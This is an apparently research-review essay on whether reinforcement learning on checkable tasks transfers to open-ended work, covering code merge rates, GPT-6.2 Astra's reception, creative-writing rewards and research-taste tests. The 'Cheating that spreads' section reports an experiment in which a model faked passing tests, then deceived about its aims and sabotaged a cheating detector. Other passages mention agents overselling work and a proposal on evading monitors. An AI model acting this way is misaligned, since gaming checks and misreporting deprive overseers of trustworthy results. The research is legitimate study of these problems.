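Here s is the number of standard deviations the reward model's score is above or below the average for the group of answers. The sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1. If the task is to write a summary of at most 300 words, a well-written summary within the limit with s = 1 gets a reward of 1.73, and a poor one within the limit with s = −1 gets 1.27. An excellent summary of 310 words gets 0. After this stage, the model's IFEval score rose to 83.3%, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 89.9% to 86.3%.

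Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) likewise put correctness before preference in *G3PO*, which ranks answers first by whether they are verifiably correct and then by a reward model's score for the reasoning. It did better than standard methods in the areas they tested. The ranking only works if a program can check part of the task, so it would be little help in choosing between two research directions.

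### Why earlier studies disagreed

The starting model helps explain why Hu and colleagues found little transfer between subjects while Huan and colleagues found more. Hu and colleagues mainly chose starting models that could already give coherent answers and follow basic instructions. Huan and colleagues' controlled RL run in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* began with Qwen3-14B-Base, which could still gain a lot from learning how to answer.

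The model's gains on individual tests support this explanation. RL on mathematics raised its average score on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7% to 53.2%. About 60% of this rise came from CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. A base model with 14 billion parameters can probably answer more than a tenth of such questions correctly, so the low starting score suggests that its answers were not in the expected form. On IFEval, where it started at 69.2%, it gained less than a point.

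DeepSeek-R1 fits the same pattern. Its developers had trained it on readable solutions before the reasoning RL stage that did little to improve its chat scores.

The starting model does not explain everything. One programming model Hu and colleagues examined seems to have started as a plain base model, yet it lost 23 points on other subjects while gaining 30 on code. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many other tasks, one model improved and the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every other task.

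Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. In their simplified mathematical account, a model first selects a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that worked on similar problems and suppresses the rest. After enough training, the chance that the model picks a suitable strategy for a new task is:

P(suitable) = P₀(favoured and suitable) / P₀(favoured)

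P₀ is the probability that the model gave those strategies before training. Suppose it initially used exhaustive search 50% of the time, algebra 30% and working backwards 20%, and a new task can be solved only by working backwards. If training favours search and working backwards, the chance of choosing correctly rises from 20% to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. If training favours search and algebra, the chance falls to zero. The same practice can therefore help with one task and hurt another, and its effect depends on what the model tended to do beforehand.

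To see whether strategies changed, the researchers had a language model classify the approaches in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. After RL on mathematics, the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Some of these approaches may have been new, but the original model may have used others too rarely for them to appear in a small sample.

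Answering a chat request takes some of the same behaviour as solving a mathematics problem, such as addressing the question and stopping once it is answered. Training with a verifier can strengthen that behaviour in a base model. But the verifier doesn't reward choosing the most useful suggestion or the right tone, so a model that already answers this way has little to gain from it in conversation.

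## Software: passing the tests and satisfying the people who use the code

Software is a good place to see whether training on checkable tasks also improves open-ended work, because a single piece of work involves both. Programs can test whether code produces the right results, and developers have trained models heavily on such tests. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about things a program can't check, such as whether other people can read the code, rely on its documentation and alter it later. A chat request and a mathematics problem, by contrast, differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a model does well on one and badly on the other.

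### Eighteen tasks from real projects

In August 2025, METR compared the two parts on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks, and METR ran the agent's code against tests it had not seen, which had come with the human solutions.

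One task asked for a function that returns part of a text and treats every emoji as one character, even if it is stored as several joined symbols. The 26 tests check, for example, that the first three characters of "hello" come out as "hel" and that a family emoji stays in one piece. They can't check whether the documentation explains the function clearly.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could not have accepted any of them without substantial extra work.

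| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Code is wordy, fragile or hard to read | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. So the agent had done useful work, but a benchmark scored only by tests would have counted these tasks as finished.

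Apart from the main function itself, the problems were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. If working code also tended to be well documented and easy to maintain, the passing attempts should have had fewer of these problems. Only four attempts passed, though, so the comparison is weak.

Ordinary programming tools can check for some of these problems automatically. They flag formatting errors and measure how much of the code the tests run. A developer could add these checks to the reward, much as DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. An LLM judge or a person would still need to assess whether the documentation is clear and the design sensible.

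Both projects are mature and have strict standards, and METR used a simple agent. METR thought that better instructions, with examples of good work from each project, might narrow the gap.

### What maintainers would merge

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

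Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had really accepted in the past. They would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore adjusted the models' results:

adjusted merge rate = share of attempts that maintainers would merge / 0.68

A model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

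Averaged over the five models, the test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of attempts maintainers would merge, and 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. Together, these differences imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers would merge about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed, even allowing for disagreement among them.

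Maintainers rejected patches for more than minor details. The gap was about as large when METR also counted patches that the maintainer thought were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Some rejected patches had style problems, but others passed the tests and still did not fix the problem or broke another part of the program.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that programmers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

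Comparing models is more informative about transfer. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of the 95 problems (60, 61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models. Sonnet 4.5 also improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Models that pass tests equally often can therefore differ in how acceptable their code is. Something else in their training must affect quality, but neither company has published enough for outsiders to identify it.

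It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were state of the art when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest models it tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the merge rates are a poor guide to current models.

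### Months of software work, days of research

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave models two far larger software projects, which he thought would take between 3 and 30 person-years, and let the models keep working. He wrote a program to coordinate the agents and spent an hour or two on guidance about goals, measurements and infrastructure. In both projects, the agents could test their progress easily and cheaply.

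Greenblatt judged that the agents did the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful human work. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large existing program in some respects, though their version had bugs and lacked some features. The other project seemed likely to produce an impressive program, but one mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

The agents wrote low-quality code and made poor choices about what to work on. They tended to declare the project finished before trying any serious improvements, and they needed reminders to tidy their code even though the instructions covered this. Greenblatt later developed ways of running the agents that he thinks would have made most of the code acceptable, which would mean the models could write better code than they did in these runs.

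He also gave the agents a machine-learning task whose results were easy and cheap to check. They had to improve something that people had already optimised heavily, and they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The agents could check their results on both kinds of project, so ease of checking can't by itself explain the drop from months to days. The need for new ideas probably explains much of it, although there may also have been little left to improve.

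On small AI safety projects, the agents handled tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was poor judgement. The agents made somewhat bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often compensated by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. This is consistent with his view that taste doesn't carry over well between fields. But he suspects some of the apparent stupidity comes from bad incentives in RL, in which case the models may have learned to stop early or oversell their work.

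All these figures are one person's estimates from trials with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He didn't name the software projects, so others can't inspect the results.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: high scores and unhappy users

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a more recent model, shows a similar contrast. It was released on November 17, 2026, for complex professional, scientific and engineering work. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 for the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

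Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals a model has to work out by exploring, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it needed a special adapter to do this. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Because a program scores these puzzles, the result is evidence about transfer to unfamiliar tasks, not about work that no program can score. Even the evidence about transfer is weaker if OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

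Many early testers disliked working with the model. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they complained that it looped unproductively, gave up on assignments too soon and wrote summaries that were hard to understand. One coding project ran worse after days of attempted improvements than it had before.

The tester Theo Browne called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst model release ever, and another tester, Matt Shumer, found it basically unusable, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). Yet Browne also praised the model for catching problems that others missed, for occasional original solutions and for much better code quality. OpenAI had advertised "cleaner code style" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For him, code quality, which METR's maintainers had found lacking, had improved, but the model was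 still frustrating to work with. His experience suggests that a model can do well on one hard-to-check part of software work without doing well on others.

In Browne's main trial, models had to rewrite TypeScript, a programming language, in another language, Rust. The original program shows what the new one should do, so the task is close to the easily checked projects on which Greenblatt's agents did well. According to the same report, a test with Astra ran for seven days without progress, a failure that a lack of checks can't explain.

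Other evidence also suggests that some of Astra's weakness is in work that a program can score. GPT-6.2 Astra only matched GPT-6 Astra on a coding-agent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to a more favourable hands-on review, 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra's results were already uneven, so a model can evidently lead on one kind of checkable task without leading on another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 on the one for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

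Mowshowitz describes the problem in terms of intelligence and wisdom. He says Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also says it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which can lead it to do more than the user asked. He found that most feedback was negative, though early testers and people who post opinions online are not a random sample of users.

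OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the launch that the models were very smart but that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with", and would prioritise this in future releases. Thibault Sottiaux, also of OpenAI, said that creative taste and ease of use still needed work. He also said that the company had made large changes in the three or four days before the launch and that some reviewers had missed them. Some early complaints may therefore concern a version that the public never used.

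The research firm SemiAnalysis tested Astra on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. They argue that most of Astra's online critics don't give it problems hard enough to show its strengths, and that opinions on social media mainly reflect how pleasant a model is. But they too rated Astra as bad at software engineering and called OpenAI's new models "extremely unpleasant to work with".

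Astra scored 37.6% on GDPx's alignment tasks, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz responded that such measures of alignment are far from satisfactory. The score is compatible with the complaint that Astra ignores what people want, because a model may respect explicit limits on its actions and still misjudge what would be helpful.

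Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Capabilities Index, has also tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results with a rubric, applying the standards it would expect of a human employee. In October 2026, the leaders were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

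Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the comparison with six models, including those two, and none met its standard for an employee. The shortfall is therefore not limited to Astra. Fable 5.2, which comes from a different company and was better received, also leads the benchmarks but falls short of that standard.

OpenAI may have trained Astra too heavily on checkable tasks. Kan and colleagues suspect something similar, that the cause was a great deal of RL combined with poor example answers in the earlier imitation stage. But they are outsiders, and OpenAI has not published which rewards it used, in what proportions, or how the model behaved after each stage.

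Other causes could produce the same complaints. OpenAI promotes Astra as using fewer tokens, and if training penalised long answers, the model might have learned to stop early and to shorten its summaries until they were hard to follow. If much of the reward came from LLM judges, the model might have learned to satisfy judges instead of users, which would match Mowshowitz's impression. To separate these causes, outsiders would need at least a version of the same model trained with less RL on checkable tasks, and the same people would have to try both versions on the same work.

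### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment on a related question, whether bad habits learned from coding rewards can spread to other work. They took a pretrained model and taught it about possible cheats on programming tasks, for example by training it further on documents that described them. One cheat was to end a program early in a way that made the tests appear to pass. They then applied RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating, and the model learned to cheat.

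As the cheating became common, the model also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It was more willing to deceive people about its aims and to cooperate with harmful requests. When asked to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it sometimes weakened the tool on purpose. The training had not rewarded any of this. The researchers argue that the model had come to associate cheating with misbehaviour in general, so reinforcing the cheating also reinforced other misbehaviour.

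After ordinary RLHF on chat requests, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled this training but often still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. In this case, misbehavior learned on code carried over to other tasks more readily than good behavior learned in chat carried over to agent work.

The remedy that worked best was changing the instructions during RL to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Anthropic said it had begun using a version of this technique in training Claude.

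The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and gave the model knowledge of the cheats, so the experiment shows that such spread is possible, not how often it happens in normal training. It also can't show whether Astra's faults arose this way. The remedy doesn't stop the cheating itself, so developers still have to close loopholes in their tests if they want code that works.

Even so, the result shows that what carries over from a coding task depends on the instructions that accompany it as well as on the score. The version of the model with permission to cheat and the version without it earned their rewards in much the same way, yet only one became broadly worse behaved. Ren's team had already found that long practice on mathematics can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, but they could only suggest why.

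## Creative writing: training for quality that no program can check

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. It solved 44.6% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), human trainers compared anonymous answers from the two models to difficult open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. A news summary, *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, reports that the trainers preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

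A large gain in mathematics therefore came without a matching gain in writing. OpenAI did not explain how else the two models' training differed, so we can't tell from the votes whether RL made the writing worse or had no effect on it.

### What professional writers prefer

Reasoning models have since become standard, and professional writers clearly prefer some of them to others. For Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors judged creative, business and everyday writing by 35 models. The table gives some of the scores with their margins of error.

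| Model | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1118 | 1097–1139 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1075 | 1053–1097 |
| Kimi K3 | 1066 | 1044–1088 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1061 | 1040–1082 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1055 | 1032–1079 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1046 | 1029–1062 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 991 | 975–1007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 955 | 930–980 |
| Kimi K2 | 885 | 859–911 |

If these scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and Kimi K3 would beat Kimi K2 about 74% of the time. Claude Opus hardly changed across versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which all scored between 1038 and 1055 with overlapping ranges. GPT-5.2 scored lower than its chat version, though their ranges overlap slightly. Similarly, o1-preview lost to GPT-4o on personal writing.

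The ranking compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show how close any of them comes to a good human author. It also leaves out GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers.

One published example shows another limit of such comparisons. Both models had to write an understated story about a man who helps an elderly neighbour look for her cat and slowly realises that she may not own one. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's story for its subtle humour and growing friendship, and called Gemini 3 Flash's generic. Yet in both stories the neighbour wears a cardigan, the cat is ginger, the man searches among hydrangeas, and he notices that there are no food bowls and no scratches on the screen door.

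A vote between two stories can't penalise a cliché they share. RL has the same problem when it scores each story relative to others from the same model. If all eight stories in a group contain a ginger cat and hydrangeas, subtracting the group's average score removes any penalty for them.

### Choosing the better of two texts

Because a program can't grade an essay, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks*, brought open-ended requests into RLVR by turning them into multiple-choice questions, which a program can check. The model reads a request and two responses, one of which a preference dataset labels as better. It reasons about them and picks A or B. The reward is 1 if it picks the labelled response and 0 otherwise. The program shuffles the order of the responses, so a model that always picks A gets the reward only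 about half the time.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Half of its tasks were multiple-choice questions, and the other half were ordinary requests whose answers a reward model scored. They also trained two comparison models using only the reward model's scores. One of these was trained on writing its own answers to the requests from the multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Average of eight tests | Creative Writing v3 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
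|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.70 | 69.73 | 2.50 |
| Reward model | 36.28 | 74.24 | 4.83 |
| Reward model, with the extra requests | 34.86 | 69.45 | 5.40 |
| Reward model and multiple choice | 38.69 | 75.65 | 6.22 |

The average score rose 5.99 points over the starting model, but training with the reward model alone raised it by 3.58. With multiple-choice questions added, the average was 2.4 points higher than one comparison model's and 3.8 higher than the other's. Half of the 5.99-point gain came from one test, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 15.5 to 39.4. On the first creative-writing test, the multiple-choice questions added only 1.4 points to the score reached with the reward model alone. Three of the eight tests measure whether a model follows explicit instructions, which a program can check.

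The program in this method checks whether the model agrees with a label, so if the people or models that labelled the data favoured long or showy answers, the model learns to favour them too. The model is also trained to judge writing rather than produce it, so the method works only if better judging leads to better writing, which isn't guaranteed. The higher scores suggest that some of the skill did carry over, but LLM judges graded the writing, and they may have the same biases as whoever labelled the data.

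### Matching a good example

The keyword method that Jiang and colleagues published in January 2026 does reward the writing itself. The keywords belong to separate key points and together make up about 15% of the reference answer. For each key point, a program finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, ignoring any words in between. The score for each key point is:

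content score = length of the longest shared sequence / number of keywords in the text that has more of them

The program averages these scores and then averages the result with a style score for features such as length.

Suppose a reference story mentions a lighthouse, a storm, a letter and a brother, in that order. A new story that mentions all four in the same order gets a content score of 1. A story that mentions them in reverse order scores 0.25, because the longest sequence it shares with the reference is one word out of four. If both stories have a style score of 0.8, their rewards are 0.90 and 0.53, even though the second story may be better.

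This matters less for factual answers. A good explanation of how vaccines work will probably mention antibodies, whoever writes it. The tests in this study covered chat and following instructions, not fiction. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions, the method raised the average score on five tests from 41.0 to 46.4, while training with a reward model raised it to 44.5. GPT-4o-mini had written the references, so the trained model learned to resemble another model's answers. The researchers used three references for each request and counted the best match for each key point, which allows some variety.

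### A game with a known answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, turned writing into a game with a definite winner. Their method, SpyRL, resembles the party game "Who Is the Spy?". Five copies of a model write a story from the same prompt, but a program hides part of the prompt from one of them, the spy. All five then read the stories and vote on who the spy is. The program can check each vote because it chose the spy.

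Suppose the prompt is "A clockmaker receives a watch that is now running backwards", and the program hides the last two words from the spy. The spy guesses that the watch has stopped and writes about a repair. The other four players, the "civilians", see the full prompt. Three of them write good stories about time going backwards, and the fourth writes a dull one. The spy gets three votes and the dull story's author gets two.

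Each voter who named the spy earns 1, and the others earn 0. The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they received:

spy's reward = −β (m_spy − m̄)

civilian's reward = (β/4)(m_spy − m̄) − λ(m − m̄)

Here m is the number of votes for that civilian, m_spy is the number for the spy, and m̄ is the average for the four civilians, which is 0.5 in this round. The constants β and λ set the strength of the two kinds of competition, between the spy and the civilians and among the civilians themselves. If both are 1, the rewards are:

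| Player | Votes received | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.50 |
| Civilian with the dull story | 2 | −0.88 |
| Each of the other three civilians | 0 | +1.13 |

The rewards add up to zero, apart from rounding. A civilian can lose despite seeing the whole prompt, so every player has a reason to write well.

The spy usually does worse, so the training algorithm subtracts the average reward for each role. In a version of the game for mathematics, the model's average accuracy on seven tests rose from 41.4% to 50.4% with this correction and fell to 37.5% without it. Training also alternated between voting and writing, switching to writing once the voters identified the spy about 90% of the time and back to voting when they made too many mistakes.

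The program can verify who the spy is but not which story is best. The writers' rewards come from votes, which are a model's opinions. The voters' instructions are to look for shallow stories, weak structure, clichés and stories that don't fit the prompt. The voters therefore act much like an LLM judge with a rubric, except that they also learn from whether they caught the spy.

Catching the spy may have little to do with quality. A voter could ignore the prose and check only whether the watch runs backwards. A story that takes the prompt in an original direction might also look suspicious. The paper describes hiding 20% of the prompt from the spy, but under the game instructions it prints, the spy sees none of it. A spy with no prompt would be easier to identify by the story's subject alone.

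Still, human readers preferred the SpyRL stories. Ten PhD students each ranked anonymous stories for 40 prompts, for a total of 400 prompts from two collections. Each prompt had one story from the original 4-billion-parameter model, one from the SpyRL version and two from versions trained by other self-play methods. The students ranked the SpyRL story above the original model's on 80% of prompts in one collection and 85% in the other, and above the story from the better of the two other methods on 74% and 72%. They ranked it above the original model's for consistency less often, on 64.5% and 73.5% of prompts. Only one student judged each set of stories, so the study provides no measure of how often two readers would agree.

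Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o agreed closely with the students, but GPT-4o's scores are less impressive than they sound because the students preferred SpyRL in about 78% of all comparisons. When GPT-4o preferred the SpyRL story overall, the students did too in 91% of cases, and GPT-4o identified 93.8% of the SpyRL stories that the students preferred. A judge that always chose SpyRL would have scored 78% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

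The same study directly tested transfer to writing. In creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4o, a version of the model trained only on the mathematics game beat the original model 40.9% of the time, even though its MATH500 score had risen from 68.2% to 79.5%. A version trained only on summarising reports won 59.1% of the time. The original model could already answer requests, so the result fits the earlier finding that mathematics training does little for the chat scores of such models. Here, it seems to have made the writing worse. However, the mathematics game differs from ordinary RLVR because the players' votes determined the writers' rewards in that game too.

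### Learning what separates experts from models

All these methods need someone or something to decide what good writing is. Researchers at Meta took published work by accomplished writers as the standard. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether LLM judges could recognise such work. They removed a section from a well-written scientific paper, had a model write a replacement of similar length, and asked a judge which was better. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics written by a model, the judges preferred the model's section every time.

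The rubrics listed claims and results from the paper that a good section should mention, so they rewarded models for summarising the whole paper in each section and penalised human authors for sensibly leaving things out. Medical rubrics had similarly encouraged overlong answers. RL with these rubrics would have pushed a model's writing further from the experts' writing.

The researchers therefore searched for rubrics that put the experts first:

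1. A model writes its own version of a passage by an expert.
2. Another model writes a rubric for the passage, and a judge scores both versions.
3. An optimiser, also a language model, looks at the cases in which the expert scored too low and revises the instructions for writing rubrics.
4. After several revisions, the writing model trains on the resulting rubrics.
5. The search starts again with the improved writer, looking for differences that remain.

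In a first trial on held-out papers, revising the instructions raised the experts' average score from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered the model's from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded including only what belonged in a section.

For fiction, the experts were Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer Prize winners whose novels are out of copyright. The model read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300. The researchers discarded passages that a model could recite. After RL, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 on a scale where the original author gets 10. Claude Opus 5 scored 6.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 4.4. On sections of Wikipedia articles, however, the trained model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9.

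The fiction ranking favours the trained model because it had practised on rubrics of the same kind. Results on scientific papers show how much this can matter. After one round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, higher than the human authors, but its score on a second set, which it had not trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round of training that included the second set reversed the drop.

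The model's prose had also changed in ways that the rubrics did not penalise. The table compares the story continuations with the original novels. In the last column, a program multiplied the rubric score by a measure of how closely 12 such features of the prose matched those of the author's passage.

| Feature | Human authors | Before RL | After RL with rubrics | After RL with rubrics and a program |
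|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Sentences doubled in length, to well over 1.5 times as long as the authors' own. The judge gave the same score whether or not the program corrected this. A program can easily count words and semicolons, so it can correct a drift that a judge misses, but these counts don't measure whether a story is interesting.

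### When the gap disappears

The procedure is meant to run until the search finds no further difference between the expert and the model. In a smaller experiment on fiction, Li and colleagues trained the rubric writer and the story writer at the same time. The rubric writer was rewarded for finding criteria on which the novelists scored higher than the model, and the story writer for meeting those criteria. Eventually the rubric writer could no longer separate the novelists from the model.

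The model still did not write as well as a Nobel laureate. When the researchers scored its stories with the fixed rubrics from their main experiment, it got 6.0 out of 10, up from 2.8 at the start but below the 8.2 from the ordinary method. The rubric writer had stopped finding a difference that still existed, so the collapse was a poor signal that training was complete.

A weak judge can also hide the difference between novelists' stories and a model's. Using the same improved rubrics, three stronger judges scored the novelists higher, but Qwen3.5-27B scored the model 0.55 points higher.

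Even a real gap may not reflect a difference in quality. The search rewards any criterion that separates the two groups of texts, and century-old novels differ from a modern model's prose in period as well as skill. The researchers told the optimiser to look for genuine quality instead of superficial signs, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. The results on scientific papers are somewhat reassuring. The gap between human authors and GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones, as one would expect if the rubrics measured quality. However, a language model had sorted the papers into these groups, so the check still depends on a model's judgement of the writing.

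### Experts and ordinary readers

People have compared the results of three of these training methods blind, counting the earlier fiction experiment by Motwani and colleagues.

| Training | Who judged | Number of comparisons | Preferred the trained model to the untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric criteria added gradually (Motwani and colleagues) | Three professional annotators | 1,500 | 70.5% |
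| SpyRL | Ten PhD students | 400 | 80% and 85% on two collections |
| Rubrics learned from novelists | The researchers themselves | 20 | 95% |
| Rubrics learned from scientific papers | The researchers themselves, on their own papers | 18 | 89% |

These results are good evidence that training can improve prose in ways people notice. The last two are the weakest, because each rests on 20 or fewer comparisons, which leaves a wide margin of error, and the judges had a stake in the outcome. For fiction, judges who prefer the trained model 75% of the time could still pick it 19 times out of 20 by luck. But the judges gave specific reasons for their choices. They said the untrained model relied on clichéd similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth", and failed to match the novelist's style.

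Every row compares a trained model with the same model before training, and SpyRL's model had only 4 billion parameters. Beating the earlier version doesn't show that a model writes as well as the leading models, let alone the novelists. The researchers at Meta had the original passages, but the blind tests they reported compared only the model's writing before and after training.

The choice of readers also matters. Surge AI argues that casual users vote quickly and reward what makes a strong first impression, such as confident prose, polished formatting and punchy phrases. Coherence, restraint, originality and depth take longer to judge. In some stories its writers read, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. A reader who skims may miss the contradiction and vote for the story with the more impressive sentences. Surge AI has a commercial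 interest in expert judgement, but its explanation is plausible.

If it is right, the choice of readers also matters for reward models. *LitBench* collected 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit to train such models, and another 2,480 to test them. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the preferences of Reddit's readers on 73% of the test pairs, and the reward models trained on *LitBench* agreed on 78%. A professional writer might prefer the other story in many of these pairs. If so, training on the readers' votes would teach a model to write for readers who skim.

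## Research judgement: TASTE and TasteVal

Research proposals are harder to judge than short stories, which readers can compare in a few minutes. A proposal may take months to carry out, and experts can still disagree afterwards about whether it was worth the time. Other parts of research are easier to check, because once someone has chosen a problem and a way to measure progress, each experiment produces a number.

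Two tests from 2026 cover different parts of research judgement. In TASTE, published in August, models judge which of two AI safety proposals is better and are scored on agreement with experienced researchers. In TasteVal, published in October, models design experiments and are scored on what the experiments achieve. The best models did little better than chance on TASTE, but the best model on TasteVal beat human experts.

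### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in reply to the questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model might invent and that no current test covers. One proposal in reply was to measure whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system after seeing traces of the system at work, such as delays. The final set had three proposals for each of 45 questions.

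Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals and gave each one an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (one worthy of a full-time researcher). They also recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers from the other discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time.

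| Preferences | Agreement with researchers in the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
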